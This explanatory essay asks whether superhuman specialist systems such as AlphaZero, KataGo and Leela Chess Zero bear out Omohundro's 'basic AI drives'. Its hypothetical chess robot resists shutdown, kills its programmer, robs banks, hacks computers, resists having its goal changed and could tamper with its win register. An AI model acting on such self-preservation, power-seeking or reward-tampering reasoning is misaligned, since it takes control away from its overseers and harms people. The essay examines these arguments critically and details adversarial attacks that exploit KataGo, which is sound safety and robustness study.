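# What AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaFold show about how far an AI system's motivations reach

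## The prediction that a chess machine would reach beyond chess

AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaFold are AI systems from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi. MuZero plays those games and Atari video games without a built-in copy of the rules. AlphaFold predicts the folded shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Such systems outperform every human in chess, Go and protein prediction, and nobody has reported one of them pursuing anything outside its task. People who study the risks of advanced AI have drawn quite different lessons from that record, partly because one of the best-known arguments in their field, made nearly ten years before AlphaZero, predicted that a chess machine would pursue things beyond chess.

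### Omohundro's chess robot

The prediction comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008, and it opens with a robot that plays chess. Omohundro predicts that, unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and gather resources regardless of the harm to anyone else. No programmer puts these tendencies in. Omohundro calls them drives, meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

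The reasoning assumes a system with a goal, a model of the world, actions that change the world, and a rule for choosing among those actions. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute lecture from March 2008, defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition covers any goal and any machinery, including neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. The system needs a model because it must have at least some ability to predict what its actions will lead to. For a robot in a room, that prediction covers more than the chessboard. The robot is a physical object with a power cable, and if somebody pulls the cable, it will play no more chess. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a recent paper on human control of AI, treats the model as the most important ingredient, arguing that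 two agents with identical final goals can differ dramatically in how dangerous they are if only one of them is good at modelling its surroundings, including the people who control it.

The choosing rule is expected utility. A utility function U gives each outcome a number, and a rational agent takes the action a for which

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

is largest. The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a. Suppose U counts games won. Suppose also that the robot's model predicts 1,000 further wins if the robot stays on, with a one-in-ten chance that someone unplugs it before the first of them. Leaving the plug alone is then worth 900 expected wins. Guarding the plug, at a cost of five games' worth of time, is worth 995. Nothing in the sum refers to fear or to a wish to live.

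Omohundro (2013) extended the example in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If the roboticist seems likely to keep trying, the robot gains by killing the roboticist, and a utility function that counts only chess gives no negative weight to murder. Money would buy chess books and chess tutors, so the robot has a reason to rob banks. More computing power would run its algorithms better, so it has a reason to break into computers. It would also resist a programmer who wanted it to also play checkers, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states each drive as a conditional (if the goal is good chess, and being off means no chess, then try to stay on) and reports that a nine-year-old nephew understands the logic easily. The same post exempts a few "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

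Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned Omohundro's claim about resources into a theorem in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). In their model, the universe consists of n separate regions, and the agent's utility is a sum over them, U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), where sᵢ is the state of region i. The agent can act in every region, but its resources determine which actions are open to it, and an action in one region can yield resources for use in another. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, meaning that Uᵢ has the same value whatever state the region is in. Suppose also that the agent can extract resources from region i, recovering any it uses to do so, and that those resources permit a plan elsewhere that scores higher than the best plan available without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from region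 i, even though the agent is indifferent to it. In a toy example, each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit yields a unit of energy, flipping a bit from 0 to 1 uses a unit, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with at least as many zeros as the neglected region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of the neglected region's bits, or all but one. If the chessboard is the region the robot cares about and the rest of the building is the region it does not, Omohundro's conclusion follows, provided that what the building contains would help to win games.

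These results are all conditional. The theorem describes an agent that finds the best possible strategy, which comes close to assuming omniscience. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it may have little bearing on what a limited algorithm will find. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates the argument with a computer chess player that has reason to avoid shutdown mid-game, but adds that this does not mean every AI system will protect itself.

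In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) questions a different condition. He points out that the paper on drives assumes from its first pages that an AI system has "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". The assumption matters because any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. If a utility function gives 1 whenever a system does what it would have done anyway and 0 otherwise, the system maximises it perfectly. Even a robot that only twitches maximises such a function, and it has no use for a bank. Saying that a chess program "maximises" its chance of winning therefore settles very little. The prediction depends on whether the program chooses its moves for the sake of some outcome in the physical world, as the robot in the story does.

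Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objected that these scenarios all presuppose a machine with explicit goal statements and a utility function at its core, and that nobody had come close to building a general intelligence of that kind. Omohundro had already argued in a 2008 talk that the starting design makes no difference, because a sufficiently powerful system will improve itself and, in doing so, sort its muddled goals into an explicit utility function. He argued that it would treat barriers around its code as further problems to solve. This reply depends heavily on self-modification, and it is hard to see how it applies to a program that never modifies its own code.

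### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Omohundro's robot maximises a utility function that somebody wrote down. The systems that now play chess and predict protein shapes acquired their behaviour through training, so what the finished system does can differ from what its designers specified.

Each of these systems contains a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise or lower one measured quantity, the training objective. In supervised learning, the network receives examples together with the right answers, such as protein sequences paired with the shapes that laboratories have measured, and the objective is the error between its answer and the right one. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score, the reward, instead of the right answers,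 and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. AlphaZero learned chess by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the system plays against itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. A specialist is a system that learned from scratch for one task or one family of tasks.

The training objective shapes the system's parameters only during training, after which they stay fixed. The trained system has a disposition, a stable tendency in what it does across situations, including ones it has not yet encountered. If the system steers toward some outcome, that outcome is its learned goal, which may differ from the training objective. The system may also have no real learned goal, only a very large stock of good chess habits.

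Omohundro's talk includes an example of how two goals can differ without anyone noticing. A chess robot will have a register that records how many games it has won. A robot that aims to win games and a robot that aims to maximize the register behave alike as long as winning is the only way to raise the count. If both can write to the register directly, the robot that aims for a high count no longer has a reason to play chess. Omohundro meant this as a warning about how to word a utility function. It applies at least as strongly to a trained system, because a training history made up entirely of honest games is equally consistent with both goals.

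A system's motivations can reach beyond its task in two ways. A system has outside ends if it wants something beyond the task for its own sake. A chess program would have an outside end if it sought praise from spectators even when praise did nothing for its results. A system uses outside means if it acts on the world beyond the task in order to do better at the task. A chess program that cared only about winning would be using outside means if it shut down other software on its computer to search more moves ahead. Everything alarming that Omohundro's robot does falls under outside means. It robs the bank for the sake of chess, and its goal remains as narrow as before. Showing that a system wants nothing but chess would therefore not refute the prediction.

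### The argument from specialists

The record of these specialist systems seems to be evidence against the prediction, and against broader worries about what trained systems come to want. The argument has the following steps.

1. Specialists such as AlphaZero and AlphaFold surpass every human at their tasks.
2. Their training objectives are narrow: the result of a game, or the error in a prediction.
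3. Nobody has seen any of them show a wider motivation, in the form of outside ends or of outside means.
4. Therefore a narrow training objective produces a narrow disposition, even in a system of superhuman ability.

The argument needs superhuman skill as a premise because Omohundro's claim is about sufficiently powerful systems. A weak chess program that left the rest of its computer alone would be no evidence for or against it. The conclusion is an induction from what people have seen a handful of systems do, in the settings where they ran, to what systems of this kind are disposed to do in general.

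A commenter on Shah's essay argues against Omohundro using chess programs, which the commenter grants intuitively seem fully goal-directed. Chess and Go programs have become superhuman and have found creative plans that humans could not find, yet nobody has seen one kill other programs on the same computer to free up computing power for a better game. The commenter doubts that a theory is useful if it cannot explain this. The comment concerns only outside means and addresses a theory of goal-directed systems, so it does not reach the general conclusion about training. But killing other programs is the misbehaviour that a chess program on an ordinary computer would have most reason to attempt if Omohundro's account fitted it.

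Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) proposes that people think of advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, rather than as a single mind with a utility function. He argues that "optimizing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task", and that strong optimisation constrains a system's behaviour by sharpening its focus on the task. His recurring example is language translation, a service that he thinks could become superintelligent and stay safe. Extensive knowledge of the world can make a translator better, and Drexler does not see this as a problem, because a system with broad knowledge can still have a bounded task.

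Drexler also addresses the theory of drives in the report. He accepts that a wide range of goals will give rise to subgoals of the kind Omohundro described, but denies that all goals do or that every intelligent system is a goal-seeking agent in the relevant sense. Reinforcement learning systems, he argues, do not seek their rewards, and training them need not produce an agent at all. He warns, however, that systems that rely on reinforcement learning are still potentially dangerous, and that the conditions under which a set of services would avoid agent-like behaviour need further study. His case rests mainly on how engineers develop AI systems and for what purposes, so the record of chess programs does not decide whether it is right.

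The strictest version comes from *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, a European research project at Utrecht University. It argues that a chess program cannot, by definition, reach beyond chess, because programmers define the space of possibilities it searches, and its goals, if it has any, mean nothing outside that space. But the post makes an exception for systems with a larger space to search. This exception depends on what the machine can do, regardless of what its training rewarded. If a military drone that can identify and kill combatants is taught chess, the post says, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent.

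The main objection to the argument from specialists starts from the same facts. AlphaZero can take in only board positions and output only legal moves, and AlphaFold can output only a predicted structure, so neither could have shown a wider goal. If that is right, people would have observed the same behavior whether the systems' dispositions were narrow or wide.

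## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: what they were trained for and how they behave

AlphaZero descends from AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. AlphaGo learned from the games of human experts and then from playing against itself. In March 2016 it won four games out of five against Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), called Lee the best player of the last decade. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, and AlphaZero applied its method to chess and shogi as well. All three programs combine learned networks with a tree search, a hand-written procedure that looks ahead through possible moves before the program chooses one.

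*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. But only the method is general. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, and the one that plays chess cannot play Go.

### What the network receives and what it can answer

In chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids, or 7,616 numbers in all. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what the grids contain. Twelve show where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side, and two more record repetitions of the position. The network receives these fourteen grids for the current position and for the seven before it, which makes 112. The other seven grids hold one value each: the player's colour, the number of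 moves so far, four facts about castling, and the number of moves without progress. The input contains nothing else about the opponent, and nothing about the clock or the computer.

The network computes two outputs from this input. The value, v, is a single number that estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The policy, p, gives a probability to every move on a fixed list. In AlphaZero both outputs come from one network, though writers often refer to a value network and a policy network.

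AlphaZero's list of possible chess moves has 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 entries. For each of the 64 starting squares, it contains 56 queen-style moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight knight moves, and nine pawn promotions to a knight, bishop or rook. Most of these are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. The list for Go has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Resigning is not on any of the lists. In matches, AlphaZero resigned under a separate rule when its estimated chance of winning fell below 5%.

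### How the program learns

Training starts from random parameters, so the first games are close to random. Before each move, the search runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not examined. There the network supplies v and p, and the search adds v to a running average for every move along the line. At each step the search gives priority to moves with a high average value, a high probability under the policy, and few visits from earlier simulations.

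Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the exact rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program that closely follows AlphaZero's design. The search picks the move c with the largest

V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c)),

where V(c) is the average value so far, P(c) is the policy's probability for c, N(c) is the number of simulations that have tried c, and N is the total for all moves. Suppose 100 simulations have run. Move A has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 80 of the simulations, so it scores 0.58. Move B has an average value of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and the other 20, and it scores 0.61. The next simulation tries B, although A looks better so far.

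The share of simulations that each move received makes up a further set of numbers, π. In training, AlphaZero picks its move at random in proportion to π, and in matches it plays the move with the largest share. It plays both sides, and at the end the rules of the game supply the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

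- (z − v)² is the squared error of the value. If the network rated a position at 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56.
- −πᵀ log p measures how far the policy departs from what the search preferred. If the search divided its simulations 80 to 20 between two moves and the policy had rated them equally, this term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the policy also gives 80% and 20%.
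- c‖θ‖² is a small penalty on large parameters. It keeps the network from fitting the accidents of particular games, and it would be the same for any task.

The next games use the adjusted parameters. A better network improves the search, which then gives the policy something better to imitate. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 more to train the network. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go. AlphaZero then played 100-game matches against the strongest available programs, with one minute per move.

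| Game | Input | Moves on the list | Training games | Match result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 8 × 8 × 119 | 4,672 | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 9 × 9 × 362 | 11,259 | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 19 × 19 × 17 | 362 | 21 million | 60 wins, 40 losses against a version of AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It relied on its neural network to pick out the few lines worth examining.

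### Where the pursuit of winning sits

No term in the loss rewards winning. The value term rewards a network as much for correctly predicting its own defeat as for correctly predicting its own victory. The policy term rewards agreement with the search, whichever moves the search selects. The preference for winning comes from the search rule, which programmers wrote to favour moves with a high V. If a programmer reversed the sign of V in that rule, the same value output would guide the program towards defeat, and further training would make the policy better at losing.

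The learned policy does acquire a preference for winning, because it is trained to imitate a search that favours winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo's policy, without any search, plays at about the level of one of the hundred best players in Europe. The tendency to make winning moves is therefore in the network's parameters. Researchers have also examined the internals of chess networks to study whether such networks do some looking ahead themselves.

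This complicates the argument from specialists, because people wrote a good part of AlphaZero's disposition by hand. The program pursues wins on the board partly because its search rule includes no other goal, which would be true however the network had learned.

### Winning by half a point

AlphaGo often gives away points when it is ahead. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning", regardless of the margin.

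Suppose that AlphaGo is choosing between two moves late in a game. The safe move wins by half a point with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses by half a point. The ambitious move wins by 20.5 points with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses by 10.5. The expected margins are

- safe: 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.49 points
- ambitious: 0.95 × 20.5 − 0.05 × 10.5 = 18.95 points.

A program that maximised its expected score would play the ambitious move. AlphaGo plays the safe one, because 0.99 is more than 0.95.

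Caution explains only some of the points AlphaGo gives up. When a game is nearly decided, many moves win with practically the same probability, and the objective doesn't favor those that keep more territory, so small errors in the estimates determine which move AlphaGo plays. Okun, who reported from the summit where AlphaGo played Ke Jie, writes that professionals thought this habit might distort comparisons between versions of AlphaGo, since a version with a three-stone head start may give its opponent ample chances to catch up.

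AlphaGo does not keep collecting points once a game is safe, which is fairly good evidence that its disposition follows its objective closely. Large leads and wins must have gone together in nearly all of its training games, so it could have come to value large leads as a stand-in for winning. A system with that value would have kept collecting points. The evidence is weaker for the learned networks taken alone, because the search relies only on an estimate of the chance of winning.

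### What changed when the score counted

A group of mostly Italian researchers built a Go program, SAI, that can aim for larger wins. Simply rewarding the score would make a program play worse, as Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, explain, because a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a near-certain win by half a point. So SAI still learns only from wins and losses. What varies is the komi, the bonus that the second player receives for moving second, usually 7.5 points. From games with many different bonuses, the network learns the chance of winning as a function of x, an imaginary number of extra points:

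ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d + x))).

Here d is the expected lead and β measures how settled that lead is. Suppose β = 1, and one move leaves SAI ten points ahead while another leaves it six ahead. The chances of winning are 99.995% and 99.75%, so the difference between the moves hardly affects the search. With an imaginary penalty of eight points, the chances become 88% and 12%. SAI's search can average over such penalties, within a range that its operators choose.

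Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, tested the effect of making a Go program greedier for points on a small 9×9 board. Three strong SAI networks played White against a much weaker one. With ordinary settings they won 97.2% of the games, by 7.5 points on average. With the greediest setting, which treats the current position as if it were even, they won 80.8%, by about 31 points. A milder setting raised the average margin to about 17 points and lowered the win rate by less than one percentage point. Against equal opponents, the strong networks playing Black won 30% of their games with ordinary settings and under 1% with the greediest, partly because a program that treats every position as even overrates its chances when it is behind.

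The researchers also asked two strong amateurs to judge 40 games without knowing which program had won them. SAI, on the milder setting, had won half. The other half had been won by Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero that maximises only its chance of winning. The judges found no wasteful moves by the winner in 90% of SAI's wins and 55% of Leela Zero's. SAI won by an average of 16 points, and Leela Zero by about 6. The two programs had different networks, so this comparison is harder to interpret than the one between SAI's own settings.

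SAI's greedy and ordinary players have exactly the same network parameters. The researchers made one of them greedy without retraining, by changing how the search uses the network's outputs.

KataGo's preference for points goes deeper. Wu's search maximises the sum of a win term, which is +1 or −1, and a score term,

c · (2/π) · arctan((score − expected score) / board width),

where c was 0.5 at first and 0.4 later. On a full-size board, finishing 19 points better than expected adds 0.25 at the higher setting, while winning instead of losing adds 2. The score term always stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so a certain win beats a certain loss at any score. Wu wanted KataGo to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps. Since KataGo also used this search in its training games, its policy learned to imitate a player that cares a little about points. The result was again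 a preference that a person had chosen.

### The clock

In a real match, time to think is the closest equivalent to the extra computing power that Omohundro's robot seeks. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero plays better when it has more time to think, so a player that cared about winning would have good reason to manage its time well, and to get more of it if it could.

AlphaGo's programmers decided how it used its clock. AlphaZero's matches had a simpler rule of one minute per move, with no thinking during the opponent's turn. In training, AlphaZero was allowed 800 simulations for every move, whether easy or hard. In KataGo's training games, Wu gave a randomly chosen quarter of the turns a long search of up to 600 positions, regardless of difficulty, and the rest a short search of up to 100. Wu later raised both limits.

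The network could not have learned to want more time under these conditions. Its input does not include time, it has no move for requesting more, and none of its choices in training ever led to a longer search and then to a better result. AlphaZero never tried to get extra time, but this is poor evidence that training for a narrow objective removes interest in outside resources. It shows what happens when people control the resource and the network has no way to influence it.

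### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

The evidence so far comes from positions roughly like those the programs met in training. A learned goal that differs from the training objective would be most likely to show in positions unlike those in training, where the two call for different moves. AlphaGo's one loss to Lee Sedol is the most famous case of its playing badly in such a position.

Lee was behind when he played an unexpected move 78 in the middle of the board. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, although it had a good answer available. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player, later worked through the position and concluded that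 Lee's move should not have succeeded.

What came next looked stranger. AlphaGo made a series of threats that any competent player could parry, and that only damaged its own position. Anders Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, a Go programmer who wrote on the day of the game, compared this to a tantrum but traced it to the arithmetic of the search. Suppose that AlphaGo has a 20% chance of winning. It considers a threat that leaves it with 15% if Lee answers and 90% if Lee ignores it. Lee will certainly answer. But the search also spends some simulations on other replies, and if a tenth of them have Lee ignoring the threat, the average comes to

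0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 90% = 22.5%.

The useless threat now looks better than a quiet move. A search that assumed the best reply would have counted only the 15%.

The objective may also explain part of the oddness. A program trained only to win is penalized no more for a heavy loss than for a narrow one, so its objective doesn't discourage desperate gambles. Kierulf argues that these moves were bad even as gambles, because they used up chances that might have mattered later. According to New Atlas, Hassabis called the failure a "gap in the knowledge of AlphaGo". That fits the record, since the program preferred the moves with the highest estimated chance of winning throughout, but its estimates were wrong.

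### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues searched systematically for failures like the one in Game 4. They trained programs called adversaries to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and let each adversary consult KataGo's network while planning its moves. Otherwise, the adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any player.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It leaves a few stones scattered through KataGo's territory and waits for KataGo to pass, then passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, those stones stop the territory from counting for KataGo, so it loses. After the researchers added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

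Another adversary, trained against the repaired program, gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. The adversary's win rate depends on how many positions KataGo examines before each move.

| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the rule against early passing | none (policy only) | 100% of 1,048 games |
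| With the rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Original | 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| Original | 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. The adversary itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. AlphaZero's design has the same kind of weakness. Wang and colleagues cite another team's attack that won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65% when the replica searched 800 positions.

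KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original ring adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training the adversary beat the new version of KataGo in 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence in later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences, and new adversaries beat all three. One of the other defences was nine rounds of training, each against a newly found attack. The other replaced KataGo's usual network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which relates distant points directly.

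| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Trick involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, from a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
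| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, from the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. But each defence mostly taught the program to handle the particular rings it had seen in training. Slightly different rings still worked against it, though a human would find them no harder to handle. Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging whether a group of stones is safe that works in its own games but fails badly on rings.

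### A different goal, or a mistake?

In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before, and it was playing the moves it rated best. If it had some goal other than winning, it should sometimes have chosen moves it rated as bad for winning. Deeper search also lowered the adversary's win rate, which makes sense if search lets KataGo detect the danger in time. A player with some other goal would have no reason to play better Go when it searched deeper.

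A mistaken belief about rings explains KataGo's behaviour in these games without an extra goal. One could still describe KataGo as pursuing positions that its network rates highly, rather than wins, because its search usually has only the network's estimate of winning. In training these positions were nearly always winning, and the adversary found an exception. On this description, KataGo resembles Omohundro's robot, which cares more about its register of wins than about the wins. But when a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search uses the true result under the rules instead of an estimate, so KataGo does not prefer a flattering estimate to a real win that its search has reached.

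The early pass is harder to classify. KataGo's policy was playing without search, so no part of the program explicitly compared the results of passing and playing on. By passing, the policy ended the game and lost. It seems more natural to describe this as a habit of passing when the game looks settled, which had worked well in training, than as a misjudgment about how to reach a goal. If so, asking how far the policy's goals reach assumes structure that the policy may not have.

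These failures all occur within Go, so they are no evidence that the programs have goals outside it. But they do bear on how much a record of good behaviour can prove. After KataGo appeared in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse games, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either flaw before their attacks in 2022. Anyone judging by KataGo's results until then would have concluded that it could tell when a large group of stones was about to die, which amateurs learn to do without much trouble.

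## Leela Chess Zero: what its play and its network reveal about learned preferences

AlphaZero's trained networks remain private, but people outside DeepMind have rebuilt its method for chess in an open-source program called Leela Chess Zero (Leela). According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, its developers spread the training over many computers, and in 2022 they switched to transformers, the type of network that large language models use. Anyone can download Leela, change its settings and examine its network, so researchers can study its preferences from both its moves and the computation behind them.

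### Slow wins

For years Leela was notorious for playing won endgames slowly. Brausch (2020), who wrote the chess program OliThink, reported in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* that it gave away pieces for nothing and made progress only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Brausch posted a game against Stockfish in which Leela was winning by move 40 but didn't give checkmate until move 192. At move 143 Leela let the black king take its last knight, which left Leela with a king and rook against a lone king. That ending takes at most 16 moves with best play, but Leela took 49.

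The training objective explains most of Leela's aimless play in won endgames. A win counts as +1 whether it takes 40 moves or 190, so once almost every move wins, small errors in the estimates can determine whether Leela mates quickly or wanders with its king. Similar errors led AlphaGo to give away points. A wasted move lowers the chance of winning only when the fifty-move limit is close. Dietrich Kappe, replying to a question in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), called Leela's endgame results quite good but their aesthetics poor.

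Leela does not seem to have learned to value extra pieces for their own sake, any more than AlphaGo learned to value large leads. A player with that preference would not have left the knight to be taken. The objective still slightly favors faster wins, because a player who drags out a won game aimlessly will occasionally reach a position where the opponent can force a draw. That risk was evidently too small for training to remove the habit.

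The developers dealt with the problem by giving the network another output. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left head", which predicts how much longer the game will last. The prediction does nothing until the search uses it. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* gives the default settings: once the value of a position is above 0.80 on the scale from −1 to +1, a move that shortens the game earns a bonus of up to

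0.03 × (1.65·Q − 0.65·Q²),

where Q is the value of the position before the move. If Q is 0.95, the largest possible bonus is about 0.029. Suppose one move has a value of 0.96 and leaves the expected length of the game unchanged, while another has a value of 0.94 and shortens the game enough to earn the full bonus. The faster move now scores 0.969, and Leela plays it. If its value had been 0.92, Leela would still have chosen the slower and safer win. In lost positions the same rule favours moves that make the game last longer.

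The rule therefore makes Leela choose the shorter of two wins that it rates almost equally. The release announcement describes this only as a hope of "reducing 'shuffling'" and reports no measurements. The change did not take effect immediately, possibly because networks with the new output were only entering training in June 2020. That month, a user posted a game in which version 0.25.1 shuffled for more than 180 moves, although Stockfish, taking over from move 31, forced mate by move 52.

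The developers also planned to use the bonus while generating training games, so that the policy would learn to avoid shuffling even without the bonus. KataGo acquired its mild preference for points in the same way. In both programs, people noticed that the objective did not determine some choices, and they added a preference to the search to settle them.

### Playing without a queen

Volunteers have built versions of Leela for odds games, in which Leela starts without some of its pieces to give a human opponent a head start. Ordinary engines play these games poorly. They evaluate each move as if the opponent will reply well, but a player missing a queen then loses whatever it does, so the search gives little basis for preferring one move to another.

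The volunteers' earliest remedy was a setting called contempt, which left the network unchanged. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that the setting specifies how much stronger the program is than its opponent. For games without a knight, the developers suggested an advantage of 250 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 81%. The setting adjusts the estimated chances of a win, draw or loss but not the policy. Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* explains that Leela then sharpens its play to suit the difference in rating. The method worked less well as more pieces were removed. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that, without its bishops, Leela neglected weaknesses in its pawns as if the bishops were still there to cover them.

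Members of the group then trained networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes further training an existing Leela network on games in which Leela, without a knight, played an engine that imitated strong humans. The new version played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move, and won 14, drew two and lost two. Another engine, Komodo Dragon, had won three, drawn eight and lost ten in its knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

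In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a discussion from December 2025, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman and the developer Kolby Mcgowan describe training a Leela network by having it play a piece down against a network that imitates human play. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns to play a piece down as one colour and like a human as the other. Its search can then look for moves that a human is likely to miss. Each network needs between 100,000 and 500,000 games, far fewer than the 44 million AlphaZero played, because it starts out as a strong player.

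The queen-odds network shows how far this training shifts the value output. notune's *LeelaQueenOdds* reports that the network evaluates the starting position without its queen as completely equal. That position is lost against perfect play, but "equal" may be about right against Maia 1900, the imitation of a human club player it trained against. The network had learned to predict results against a weaker player, while the score for a win stayed the same.

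An ordinary search undid part of the effect of training the network. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that the queen-odds network won more often as it searched further, but only up to about 800 positions per move. Beyond that, the search found the best replies to its own traps and stopped choosing them. Joshi's replacement searches as usual on Leela's turns. On the opponent's turns, it does so only until a position has received a fixed number of visits, and then it freezes each reply's share of those visits.

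Suppose the limit is 40, and that after 40 visits a natural-looking capture has received 30 and a less obvious refutation has received 10. An ordinary search would move nearly all later visits to the refutation once it proved strong. The new search keeps sending 75% of them to the capture, so a trap that works against the capture keeps a high average value. This had a large effect on results against a fixed opponent.

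| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The resulting bots exploit weaker opponents in ways the ordinary engine does not. In examples from Lichess, the website where these bots play, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange and choosing pawn structures that few humans have ever played. Kaufman, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), says the bots choose the move with the best practical chance against an imperfect opponent. Some of this is sound handicap strategy. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman points out that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against anybody, since being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four.

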